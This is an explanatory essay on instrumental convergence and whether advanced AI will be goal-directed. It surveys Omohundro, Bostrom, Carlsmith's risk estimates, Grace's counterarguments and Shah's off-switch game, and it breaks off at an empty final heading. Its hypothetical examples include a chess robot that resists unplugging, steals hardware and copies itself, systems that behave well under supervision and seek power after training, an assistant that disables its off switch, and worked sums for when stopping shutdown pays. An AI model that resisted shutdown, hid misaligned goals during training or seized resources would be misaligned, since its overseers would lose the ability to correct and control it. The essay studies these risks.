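# Will advanced AI be goal-directed? The forecast behind instrumental convergence

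## What does instrumental convergence say?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would have reason to seek the same means, such as survival, resources and power. Since 2007, writers on artificial intelligence have developed it as a way to predict something about very capable machines before anyone knows their goals. It has become one of the main reasons people fear that advanced AI could take control away from humans. Philosophers and computer scientists still argue over how much it proves.

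### Final goals and instrumental goals

A final goal is something a person or system pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one they pursue because it helps them reach a final goal. For someone saving up for a flight to see a sister abroad, the visit is the final goal and getting the money is an instrumental one. A neighbour saving up for cello lessons has a different final goal but the same instrumental one. Money helps with so many things that we can safely guess a stranger would like more of it, even without knowing what they would spend it on.

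The same reasoning applies to machines. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) repeats two stock examples, that a dead robot can't fetch the coffee and that a dead robot can't make paperclips. These goals have little in common, but either one gives a robot a reason to stay in working order.

### Omohundro's basic drives

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave the first full account of the idea in *The Basic AI Drives*, which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008. Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", which the paper defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". For this reason, Omohundro rejected the common hope that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless.

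Omohundro's favourite illustration was a chess-playing robot. In Omohundro (2009), *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 conference talk, the robot's only goal is chess, but it ends up resisting its owner's attempts to unplug it, breaking into other machines to copy itself, and stealing resources, though nobody programmed it to do these things. The robot can't play chess without power, so it rates being shut down as a very bad outcome. More computing hardware would improve its play, and its goal gives it no reason to care whose hardware it takes.

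Self-improvement is especially important in this account because a system that can rewrite its own software can make changes that benefit it for the rest of its future. This gives it a strong reason to look for such changes. But a careless rewrite could alter the system's goals, and all its later efforts would then go towards something else. So the system also has a reason to study itself closely, clarify its goals, and protect them from tampering. Omohundro thought that designers would struggle to prevent self-improvement by locking a system out of its own code, because an intelligent system with a reason to improve itself would treat the lock as another problem to solve.

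Omohundro (2016) later reduced each drive to a single conditional in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If your goal is to play good chess, and more resources would help you play better chess, then you should try to get more resources. The other conditionals replace resources with copies of oneself, better algorithms or an unchanged goal. Almost any simple goal can replace chess, and the argument applies to companies and bacteria as much as to robots. Omohundro made an exception for what he called "perverse" goals. For example, a machine whose goal is to turn itself off has no reason to protect itself. He did not think many real systems would have such goals.

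### Bostrom's thesis

The philosopher Bostrom (2012) named the idea in *The Superintelligent Will*, and most later writers start from that paper's wording. Bostrom's thesis is that some instrumental goals are convergent, meaning that achieving them would improve an agent's chances of reaching its final goal for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. Bostrom credited Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an inner urge that willpower might resist. Nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, but most people file them because failing to do so brings trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they care about.

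Bostrom named five convergent goals and attached conditions to each. The first is self-preservation. If an agent's final goal extends into the future, the agent can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. The agent doesn't have to value survival for its own sake. But a program that can copy itself freely may have little reason to protect any one copy.

The next instrumental goal is what Bostrom called goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's present final goals. If a paperclip maker came to prefer staples, it would stop making paperclips, which is a loss by its present standard. This applies only to final goals, since an agent will revise its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. An agent might still change its final goals in some cases. For example, if nobody would make a deal with it otherwise, it might adopt a new final goal of keeping its promises and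 let others verify the change.

The third goal is cognitive enhancement, because better reasoning and information lead to better decisions. How much an agent gains from them depends on its situation. An agent with reliable expert advice may need little intelligence of its own. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

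The fourth is technological perfection, which means finding more efficient ways to turn inputs into whatever the agent values, such as faster algorithms or cheaper construction. The last is resource acquisition. With mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any purpose, and Bostrom argued that an agent with a modest goal could still want ever more of them. Suppose a machine's goal is to maximise its chance of having exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and building better instruments to check the count. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if the machine gives up nothing it values by continuing, it has a reason to do so.

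Tarsney points out that many, if not all, of the goals on such lists are forms of power, in the broad sense of an ability to get what one wants. Much of the later literature therefore discusses "power-seeking" instead of the separate goals.

### From convergence to danger

The argument that AI could disempower people is roughly that, if power is useful for most final goals, capable AI agents will tend to seek it by default. Their developers would find it hard to be sure, before releasing a system, that training had removed this tendency. An agent with abilities well beyond human ones might succeed in gaining power, and people could permanently lose control of their future. Each of these steps has critics. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, for example, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that a means would be useful to an agent from the claim that the agent will pursue it.

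Readers often confuse instrumental convergence with another of Bostrom's claims, the orthogonality thesis, which is that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit on what its final goals could be. Orthogonality is a reason to doubt that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be kind, since a superintelligent machine could in principle care only about the decimals of pi. But orthogonality implies very little about what such a machine would do. Convergence implies that in many situations it would have a reason to gather as many resources as it could and to remove anything that threatened it, including people. The argument for danger uses orthogonality to show that intelligence does not guarantee good final goals, and convergence to show why many other goals could lead to the same trouble.

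### What it means to pursue a goal

Instrumental convergence concerns goal-directed systems. Informally, these are systems that tend to choose whatever makes some outcome more likely, including in situations they have not met before. A printed list of directions and a car's route planner will both get a driver to the station on an ordinary day. If a fallen tree blocks the road, the list is useless, but the planner finds another way, and it would do the same in a city where nobody had ever used it. Goal-directedness comes in degrees, and a system can have a good deal of it in one domain and none elsewhere. The planner is goal-directed to some degree in choosing roads, but it does nothing to secure its own power supply or to stop the driver from switching it off.

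Tarsney's rough description of an artificial agent is more demanding than this. Such an agent has goals in the external world and beliefs about it, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals.

Theorists usually make the idea precise with expected utility. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Weighting each result by its probability gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected value of £3. Two changes turn this into a general account of decisions. Money is not all that matters to people, so utilities take its place: numbers that represent how desirable the agent finds each outcome. And since agents seldom know the true chances, the formula uses credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. The expected utility of an act *a* is then

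EU(a) = sum over states s of Cr(s) × U(outcome of a in s)

Here each state *s* is a way the world might be, Cr(s) is the agent's credence that the world is that way, and U is the agent's utility function. Suppose a walker thinks the probability of rain is 0.8, and assigns a utility of 10 to arriving dry with free hands, 8 to arriving dry with an umbrella and 0 to arriving wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, because the walker arrives dry with an umbrella whatever the weather. An expected utility maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, according to one fixed utility function, so it would take the umbrella.

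The formula puts no limit on what an agent may value, so it can illustrate convergence. Suppose the chess robot assigns a utility of 1 to each further game it plays, and someone reaches for the plug. If the robot does nothing, it plays no more games, and the expected utility is 0. If it tries to block the person's hand, and has a credence of 0.5 that this will succeed and allow another 1,000 games, the expected utility is 500. The robot therefore tries to block the hand, although its utility function contains no term for survival. The calculation is the same if the robot values paperclips or cups of coffee instead of games.

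The result reverses if the utility function also subtracts 2,000 whenever the robot interferes with a person. Blocking then has an expected utility of 0.5 × (1,000 − 2,000) + 0.5 × (0 − 2,000) = −1,500, so the robot leaves the hand alone. This is consistent with Bostrom's claim, which covers "a wide range" of goals rather than all of them.

A maximiser need not calculate expected utilities. Bales distinguishes a system that stores credences and utilities and calculates with them from one that merely behaves as if it did. Any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms will behave this way. The weaker "as if" reading is enough for predicting behaviour.

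### Language models and AI agents

Most of today's best-known AI systems are built on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to write, translate, summarise and do other language tasks. Nobody builds these systems by writing down a utility function. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers make a large language model. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple connected units. Each connection has a numerical strength, or weight, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the network's output.

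Pretraining comes first and uses the most data. Developers train the network on billions or trillions of examples, and at this stage a language model learns to predict the text that comes next. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but which developers have not yet trained to be an assistant.

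Developers then refine the base model, with reinforcement learning as one of their main methods. The model produces an output, and the training process scores it and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores are based on people's preferences. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or programming, developers can reward correctness directly. "Reward" is a technical term for the score that guides these adjustments, and it does not imply that the finished model values the score or anything else.

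An AI agent, in the commercial sense, is software in which a model uses tools over many steps to finish a task. The tools might include a web browser, a memory or control of a computer. Developers call the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". An agent asked to repair a faulty program might read the files, plan a change, make it, run the tests and revise the plan if a test fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI agents as pursuing goals and adds that users often specify these goals in ordinary language. Such a goal may be a task that takes only an afternoon. Tarsney thinks language models are not very agentic on their own, but accepts that they can behave agentically inside a larger system of this kind.

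Calling a product an "agent" does not establish that it is one in Bostrom's sense, with final goals that it would protect and gather resources for. Bostrom's thesis is about what agents with goals have reason to do, and it leaves open whether any particular machine is such an agent. Applying it to future AI requires the goal-directedness premise, which is the further claim that advanced AI systems will be goal-directed in the way and to the degree that convergence arguments require. Thorstad notes that many of those arguments simply assume that AI agents are well modelled as having goals and optimising for them. Tarsney thinks it is far from obvious that a highly capable system must be an agent, but likely that people will choose to build increasingly agentic systems, because a machine that can carry out complex plans by itself can replace human labour.

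## Where does a forecast enter the argument?

The reasoning that leads from instrumental convergence to a prediction about AI has three steps:

1. If a system pursues goals consistently enough, then survival, resources and power will usually serve its goals, and it will tend to seek them.
2. Advanced AI systems will pursue goals consistently enough.
3. Therefore advanced AI systems will tend to seek survival, resources and power.

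Anyone who accepts steps 1 and 2 must also accept step 3, but the two premises need different kinds of support. Step 1 is a conditional, and it could be true even if nobody ever built a goal-directed machine. Step 2, the goal-directedness premise, is a forecast about which machines people will build and how those machines will behave.

The hay trade once depended on a forecast in the same way. People keep horses for racing, ploughing or company, but they all have to feed them, so hay is a convergent means for horse owners. A hay merchant in a large city in 1900 could be certain of this and still not know how much hay the city would buy in 1930. That depended on how many people would still keep horses, which in turn depended on engines, fuel prices and customers' tastes. The city trade collapsed because far fewer people there kept horses, even though horses still ate hay.

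### What is possible and what is likely

Step 2 does not follow from the fact that goal-directed machines are possible. Engineers have flown a steam-powered aeroplane, but no airline operates one. The orthogonality thesis doesn't support step 2 either, because it is also a claim about possibility. Bostrom described a graph with intelligence and final goals as its axes, where each point is a logically possible agent. He added that it might not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent any goal we choose. The graph doesn't show which of these agents developers will build, or whether they will build an agent at all.

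To show that goal-directed AI is likely and not just possible, a forecaster has to know what engineers will be able to build and at what price. Training may also produce goal-directed systems that nobody intended, or fail to produce the ones developers wanted. The forecaster also has to know whether customers will want machines that choose their own means to an end or machines that do one set job. A theory of rational choice isn't enough to answer these questions.

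Bostrom listed three ways to predict what a superintelligent agent would do. If its designers are competent, we can expect it to pursue the goal they gave it. If they copied it from a human brain, it may have inherited that person's motives. If we know neither of these things, we can still rely on instrumental convergence. Each method assumes that the agent has a final goal, and helps us guess that goal or predict the agent's behavior without knowing it. We can't use any of them to find out whether a future system will have such a goal.

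### From useful means to pursued means

Step 1 combines two claims that Thorstad separates. Bostrom states both in one sentence, joined by the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain means would help with a wide range of final goals. The second, which he calls Goal Pursuit, is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. Many later writers define instrumental convergence as Goal Realization alone, and then assume or argue that Goal Pursuit follows.

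Thorstad thinks that Goal Pursuit is much harder to establish, because agents usually have several goals and are not always willing to pursue one at the expense of all the others. For example, money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law, and so would not rob a bank tomorrow even with a guarantee of getting away with it.

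This example doesn't count against the goal-directedness premise. Someone who declines to rob a bank may be pursuing goals very consistently, with other people's welfare among them. The chess robot that loses 2,000 units of utility whenever it interferes with a person is also a maximiser, and it lets people unplug it. The assumption that AI agents have goals and optimise for them is a separate gap in the argument, which Thorstad mentions only in passing. A car's route planner never tries to secure its own power supply, even though it has no moral values that would stop it. The forecast in step 2 is about whether advanced AI will resemble the route planner in this respect.

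Goal Pursuit is still too weak to support a prediction of disaster, because it leaves open how much power an agent would pursue. Thorstad therefore formulates a third claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, on which a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. Most people want a monthly salary, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad attributes this partly to the poor chances of success, but also to most people finding world domination unappealing.

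In an older reply to this kind of comparison, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) argued in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that people's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances. They are about as capable as their neighbours, they live under laws, and gaining power usually takes a great deal of effort. Few people devote their lives to starting a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. An AI system that could gain power easily might therefore show less restraint than a person does. The cheque example illustrates the effect of effort well, but picking up the cheque hurts nobody, so the example doesn't address Thorstad's point about scruples.

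Defenders of the argument usually answer that AI systems may be misaligned, meaning that they have goals their designers didn't intend. Thorstad replies that some misalignment would be unsurprising, but that only a much stronger kind would support a prediction of disempowerment. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but it would have no obvious reason to overthrow anyone. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would require a system to give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or to value some other goal so highly that achieving it would outweigh that loss. The argument therefore needs a forecast of which goals AI systems will have, in addition to the forecast that they will have some.

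Carlsmith described instrumental convergence as an empirical claim, so even step 1 could be false of particular systems. His example was an AI system that runs an electricity grid. Its designers want it to supply towns A and B, but in certain storms it plans, cleverly and strategically, to supply only town A. We can imagine that it never considers any plan that involves gaining power over people, perhaps because its training discouraged that line of thought. Carlsmith didn't rule this out, but he thought it might be hard to arrange, because the system would have to keep overlooking something helpful that it was able to notice.

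Carlsmith also cited an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated players at hide-and-seek. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. But the players learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps, and the hiders eventually locked the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. He added that it was unclear how much planning the players did, and that nobody had tried to discourage them from grabbing things.

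### How openly do the main arguments state the forecast?

The goal-directedness premise is visible in the founding papers, but mostly as a definition or a choice of subject.

Omohundro claimed that certain drives would appear in "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design", and began his argument with "goal-seeking systems". He counted a system as AI only if it has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world, so advanced AI has goals by definition. The forecast comes in when we ask whether the machines that companies and governments build will be AI in this sense. A program that translated contracts flawlessly might not be, however advanced, and his argument would then not apply to it.

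Bostrom's thesis is about "agents" throughout, and his case for self-preservation starts from an agent that already has a final goal. He defined intelligence as, roughly, skill at prediction, planning and means-end reasoning, so a superintelligence would be very good at working out how to achieve a given goal. But it might have no goals of its own, just as a locksmith can work out how to break into a house without wanting to burgle it.

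Bostrom's conclusion was also more cautious than step 3. He wrote that we can't "blithely assume" that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal would leave people alone. A warning like this is justified if there is a real chance that someone will build such a system. Predicting that advanced AI *will* seek power, or that disaster is the most likely outcome, requires much more.

Carlsmith made the forecast explicit in a report published in April 2021, while he was working for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. He limited the report to systems with three properties. Such a system has advanced capabilities, meaning it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or political strategy. It engages in agentic planning, using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. It also has strategic awareness,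 meaning its model is good enough to represent what would happen if it gained or lost power over people. Carlsmith called these "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

Carlsmith's examples show how much the definition leaves out. AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players, is an agentic planner, but it models only the Go board, so it has no strategic awareness. A language model doesn't qualify just because it writes an excellent business plan on request, since it may not be choosing its words to promote any objective of its own. Carlsmith included planning because he thought the usual arguments about the value of power apply only to systems that think in a goal-oriented way. He also said that vagueness about such concepts was one of the most likely ways his whole argument could mislead.

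His next premise is that there will be strong incentives to build APS systems. He used "incentives" in an unusually broad sense. In his example, if people will pay for tables, and the cheapest way to make one is from flammable wood, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even though buyers would be just as happy with fireproof ones. The premise therefore covers three possibilities. People may want systems that plan because they are useful. The most efficient way to develop some other ability may produce systems that plan. Or planning may emerge as a by-product in very sophisticated systems, whether or not anyone wants it. Carlsmith gave the most weight to usefulness, and said he would be substantially comforted to learn that APS systems had no special advantage at the tasks people care about.

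He also listed considerations on the other side. Tasks such as translation or classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. Developers could also choose other designs because they fear the risks he described. He added that people have often been wrong to argue that AI will need a certain ability for a task because humans use it.

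A year later, *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) put the premise first in its outline of the standard argument for existential risk, or "x-risk", meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, outlined the argument to look for weaknesses in it. The first claim is that, if people build superhuman AI systems, any given one is likely to be goal-directed. The second is that the outcomes these systems pursue will probably be about as bad for humans as an empty universe. The third is that such systems would be able to take control of the future, either quickly or by gradually accumulating power and resources.

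Grace listed three reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is likely to be valuable, for example economically. Machine learning may produce goal-directed systems even when developers don't intend it. And "coherence arguments" may imply that a somewhat goal-directed system will become more strongly goal-directed over time. The first two reasons largely match Carlsmith's, but the third is an argument about rational choice, and he didn't rely on it for his incentives premise.

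Grace's objection is partly about measurement. Each of these reasons describes a pressure towards goal-directedness of some finite strength, and a disaster would require some amount of goal-directedness between that of a rock and that of a perfect maximiser. Until someone estimates both the strength of the pressures and the amount required, a list of pressures in the same direction doesn't show that they will cause a catastrophe, or how soon. Carlsmith did at least attach numbers to his premises.

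### What the forecast is worth in Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith gave a probability to each of six premises about the period up to 2070, assuming the premises before it are true. The last column of the table shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
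| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of those in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The result is a probability of about 5%. To see what the incentives premise contributes, suppose that a reader accepts everything else but thinks strong incentives unlikely, and replaces 80% with 20%:

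0.65 × 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.013

The total falls to about 1.3%, a quarter of what it was. A reader who was certain of strong incentives would get only 6.4%, because Carlsmith was already fairly confident of them. Revising this premise alone can therefore remove most of the estimated risk but can't add much.

The 1.3% is probably a little low even for someone who shares the reader's doubts. Carlsmith pointed out that his total is a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without every premise being true. For example, somebody might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, even without a strong incentive. He thought such scenarios might add a percentage point or two to his own figure.

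The calculation also doesn't show how likely Carlsmith thought it was that advanced AI would be goal-directed. His 65% is for systems that are highly capable, plan *and* understand their strategic situation. A reader might be certain that AI will outperform the best scientists well before 2070, but see only an even chance that anyone will be able to make such a system plan. This reader would enter 50% in the first row, and would look more sceptical about AI progress than Carlsmith despite expecting more of it. Doubts about goal-directedness can lower either of the first two figures, and the first also reflects unrelated doubts.

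These numbers are one careful forecaster's estimates from 2021, when his example of a language model was GPT-3. Carlsmith asked readers to hold them "very lightly". His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he tried low and high values for every premise, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note raising his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note gave no new figures for the separate premises, so the increase is not evidence that he had become more confident about incentives or planning.

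### All systems, most systems or one?

Step 2 doesn't specify how many "advanced AI systems" it covers. Omohundro's phrase "of any design" suggests all of them. In Grace's outline, any given superhuman system is likely to be goal-directed, which amounts to most of them. Carlsmith's argument requires only some of the deployed systems to seek power, and he adds up the damage across them.

An argument for danger doesn't require every advanced system to be goal-directed, but the fewer goal-directed systems a forecaster predicts, the more powerful each has to be for the argument to succeed. Suppose that ninety-nine out of a hundred advanced systems only translate documents and design bridges, while the last pursues a goal of its own. That system is still dangerous if it can overpower everybody else, but it has to do so alone, against people who have the other ninety-nine to help them.

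Bostrom's most dramatic conclusions, such as the unlimited pursuit of resources, concern a single superintelligent agent with no serious rivals. He accepted that when agents face others of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the picture in ways nobody fully understood. Carlsmith expected any APS systems to appear alongside a wide variety of other AI systems, which might help people manage the danger.

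Grace described a future in which it matters how much advanced AI is goal-directed, because some of it is but most is not. Most customers want systems like the text generator GPT or the image generator DALL-E, which transform an input in a known way without trying to bring anything about in the world. Companies that try to build such systems have no trouble doing so. A few systems are at least as agentic as humans, but they make up a small part of the economy. Whether people are safe depends on the goals and capabilities of those few systems.

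Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied to Grace in one line that narrow systems that don't optimise can exist but won't matter. If he is right, the number of harmless systems is irrelevant, and the forecast should be about the most powerful ones. But he gave no argument in that reply, and two claims still need support. The first is that somebody will build powerful optimisers, which is the goal-directedness premise again in its "at least one" form. The second is that a large population of capable non-optimising systems would make no difference to what the optimisers could get away with. The second claim is far from obvious, because such systems might do much of the world's research, guard its computer networks and watch for signs of trouble.

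The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein gave a longer answer. They began with a weaker definition, under which a system is goal-directed if it ensures fairly reliably that some objective gets achieved, whatever goes on inside it. They argue that people will build such systems because people have objectives. If an AI system only gives advice and humans carry it out, they count the humans and the AI together as one goal-directed system.

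Grace had suggested that a system could be good at bringing about a result without searching for strange new ways to do it. Jenner and Treutlein replied that this depends on how hard the result is to achieve. They agreed that it could work for driving a car from one place to another. But a system that reliably did something humanity currently cannot do, such as preventing every disease, would almost by definition have to find new methods. They expected most of those methods to include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people. They also expected competition to make objectives harder. Winning an election may be manageable for an AI system that places advertisements, but it becomes harder once the other party has a similar system.

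Their definition makes step 2 easy to accept, since hardly anyone doubts that people will want AI to get difficult things done. But it makes step 1 harder to defend. The chess robot resists being unplugged because it compares all its options by how much chess they lead to. A system that merely gets a result reliably may not compare options that way, so we need a separate argument that it would seek power. Counting humans as part of the system creates a similar difficulty, because people who receive a plan that involves manipulating their neighbours can refuse to carry it out.

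The claim about new routes also needs evidence from particular fields. A mathematician who proves a theorem by an unexpected method has found a new route to a hard objective without taking anything from anyone. Preventing all disease might be different, because it would require laboratories, money and the cooperation of governments. Jenner and Treutlein acknowledged that people won't knowingly build systems that lead to bad outcomes, so their argument also depends on developers missing a problem or noticing it too late to correct it. They thought this quite likely, but said the whole disagreement might depend on it. They also accepted that they had judged the difficulty of the decisive objectives by "fuzzy intuitions" rather than a quantitative argument.

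## How goal-directed must a system be for convergence to apply?

People call everything from a thermostat to an expected utility maximiser "goal-directed". The claim that goal-directed systems will tend to seek survival, resources and power is plausible for some of these systems and plainly false for others. A forecast that advanced AI will be goal-directed is therefore of little use until we know how much goal-directedness, and what kind, the convergence claim requires.

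### Five properties under one name

The term covers at least five properties, and a system can have one without the others.

A thermostat has *consistency*. It pushes a room towards the same temperature whether the cold comes from a snowstorm or an open window. But it can't *search for new routes* to that temperature, the way a car's route planner can search for new roads to the station. A system's *horizon* is how far into the future it considers the outcomes of its choices, and its *scope* is how much of the world its goal concerns. Winning one chess game has a short horizon and a scope of 64 squares, while ending malaria would take years and involve dozens of countries. A goal may also be the system's *own* or *borrowed* from a user. If a user who wanted to sell a house decides to keep it, an assistant with a borrowed goal stops looking for buyers, while one with its own goal of selling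 the house carries on.

These distinctions explain why ordinary chess programs don't resist being unplugged, even though they play better than any human. They plan only to the end of the current game and consider only what is on the board. Omohundro's chess robot is different because its goal covers all the games it might ever play and its model of the world includes plugs and owners.

A system needs some consistency to pursue any convergent goal, and it nearly always needs some search. A robot vacuum returns to its charger when its battery runs low because a programmer wrote a rule for that. The rule keeps the vacuum running, but the vacuum won't stop its owner from removing the battery, because no rule covers that case and the vacuum can't work out a response.

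Horizon, scope and ownership matter more to some convergent goals than to others.

| Convergent goal | What it depends on most | A case where the reason disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | A horizon beyond the current task | A program on its last job |
| Keeping present final goals | A long horizon and a goal of the system's own | An assistant that follows its user's changing wishes |
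| Better reasoning | Enough time for the improvement to pay off | A player in a timed chess game |
| Better technology | A long horizon and a wide scope | A robot sent out for milk |
| Resources | A goal that more resources would keep advancing | A route planner that has already found the best road |

Grace gives the example of a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game, and so shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to invest in better play. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagined a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would delay the milk, so it would be irrational given the machine's goal.

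A goal can sound modest and still have a wide scope. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can always use more matter and energy to become more certain that it has succeeded, but it could stop if it counted the job as done once it was 99% confident. Richard Ngo and colleagues accordingly based their case for power-seeking on "broadly-scoped" goals in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They argued that a system with misaligned goals of this kind would behave well as long as it expected its supervisors to penalise anything else, and would seek power more directly after training.

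Philosophers also disagree about whether goal preservation belongs on the list. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. Gallow sides with Bostrom on this point.

### From thermostat to utility maximiser

Grace imagined a spectrum of goal-directedness with a thermostat at one end. Next comes a thermostat with a better algorithm for adjusting the heat, then one that also controls the windows. Near the far end is a system that takes every worthwhile opportunity to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit, by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Grace added that a single spectrum may be too simple because, for example, how consistently a system evaluates its options may have little to do with whether it tends to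 make itself more coherent.

No physical system can maximise utility perfectly, because that would take more computation than any machine could perform. Grace therefore calls every real goal-directed system, including humans, a "pseudo-agent". Grace thinks humans are close enough to maximisers to be alarming. But there may also be a large class of "weak pseudo-agents", which make some outcome much more likely while resembling a maximiser even less than humans do.

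A household robot might be built from a huge number of if-then rules. If it is in the hallway, it moves north. If it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to its waist. With enough well-chosen rules, the robot could reliably tidy a house. But it never compares plans by how tidy they would leave the house, so it won't discover that locking the children out would help. It also has no tendency to become more coherent, unless one of its rules happens to push it that way.

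Jenner and Treutlein's point about hard objectives applies to such designs. Reflexes may be enough to tidy a house or, in Grace's other example, run a social media account, but a robot building the first base on Mars would face problems that nobody had written a rule for.

Customers may not want the most goal-directed systems. They value goal-directed machines because these save them from working out every step themselves, and a weak pseudo-agent already does some of that. A maximiser would do more, but if small errors in specifying its goal lead to bad results, its users will suffer some of the harm. Grace therefore expects demand to settle at a level of pseudo-agency that gets users much of what they want without side effects that outweigh the benefits. This would probably still be more than is good for society, since some of the side effects would fall on other people. Grace offers as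 minor evidence that employers often prefer staff who follow rules predictably to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

Grace objects that we don't know how strong the forces towards goal-directedness are, or how much goal-directedness convergence requires. This objection becomes more pressing when we consider the properties of goal-directedness separately, because market demand might push strongly towards search and hardly at all towards long horizons. The amount required also varies with the circumstances, and a simple calculation can show by how much.

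### A calculation about being switched off

Suppose that a system values each job it completes at 1, and that H jobs remain, including the current one. There is a 20% chance that its operators will switch it off after the current job. It could prevent this at a cost of 1, perhaps because the precautions would take up effort worth one job. The system will finish the current job either way, so only the other H − 1 jobs are at stake. Its expected gain from preventing the switch-off is

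gain = 0.2 × (H − 1) − 1

If H is 1, the gain is −1, and the system has no reason to interfere. If H is 6, the gain is zero. If H is 100, the gain is 18.8, and the system has a strong reason to stay on. Only the horizon differs between the three cases, since the goal, the abilities and the risk are the same.

Researchers often represent a horizon with a discount factor instead of a fixed number of jobs. With a discount factor of 0.99, each job counts for 1% less than the one before it. An endless series of future jobs is then worth 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … = 99, and the gain is again 18.8. With a discount factor of 0.5, the endless series is worth only 1, and the gain is −0.8. A system with unlimited future work can therefore still lose more than it gains by acting to survive.

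A long horizon doesn't guarantee that the system will resist shutdown either, because it may also care about how it achieves its goals. If it assigns a disvalue of 50 to defying an instruction, the gain at H = 100 becomes 18.8 − 50 = −31.2, and the system lets its operators switch it off. But each extra job adds 0.2 to the gain, so the gain turns positive again once H exceeds 256. Developers who relied on such a penalty would need to know both how large it was and how far ahead the system looked.

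Developers could also try to limit how far ahead a system plans. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has described an arrangement in which a person decides each day what a system should do, and the system plans only for that day. Such a system could be extremely powerful without pursuing any long-term goal. But Shah thought that very powerful optimisation over a single day probably would not be safe.

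### Goals borrowed from a user

Shah has also argued that a system that takes its goals from a person lacks some of the usual convergent incentives. Suppose an AI assistant is helping Shah pursue one goal, and it changes course when Shah takes up a different one. The assistant was directed all along at whatever Shah wanted, so it had no reason to protect the original goal from change.

Whether an assistant would resist being switched off depends on how sure it is of what its user wants. Shah cited a simple model of this called the off-switch game. In a small example, an assistant is considering whether to delete some old files. It thinks there is a 60% chance that its user would want this, making the deletion worth 10, and a 40% chance that the deletion would be a mistake, worth −10. If the assistant disables its off switch and goes ahead, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.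 If it leaves the switch alone, and the user will press it only to prevent a mistake, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the assistant expects to achieve more of what it values if its user can stop it.

This reason for deferring disappears if the assistant becomes certain that the user wants the files deleted, since both options are then worth 10. The reason also depends on the user having good judgement. If the user pressed the switch at random half the time, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 1, and the assistant would do better to disable it.

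A system that pursues its user's goals still has some convergent incentives. An assistant to somebody who wants to get rich will look for money, because its user would. Shah claimed that it wouldn't acquire further instrumental goals of its own. If it came across a new kind of resource, it might check what the user would do before taking any. This assumes the system can represent its own uncertainty and resolve it by watching or asking. Shah accepted that existing methods of training systems to imitate people didn't guarantee this, so a system trained by those methods might take the resource, leave it or burn it.

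### What the power-seeking theorems prove

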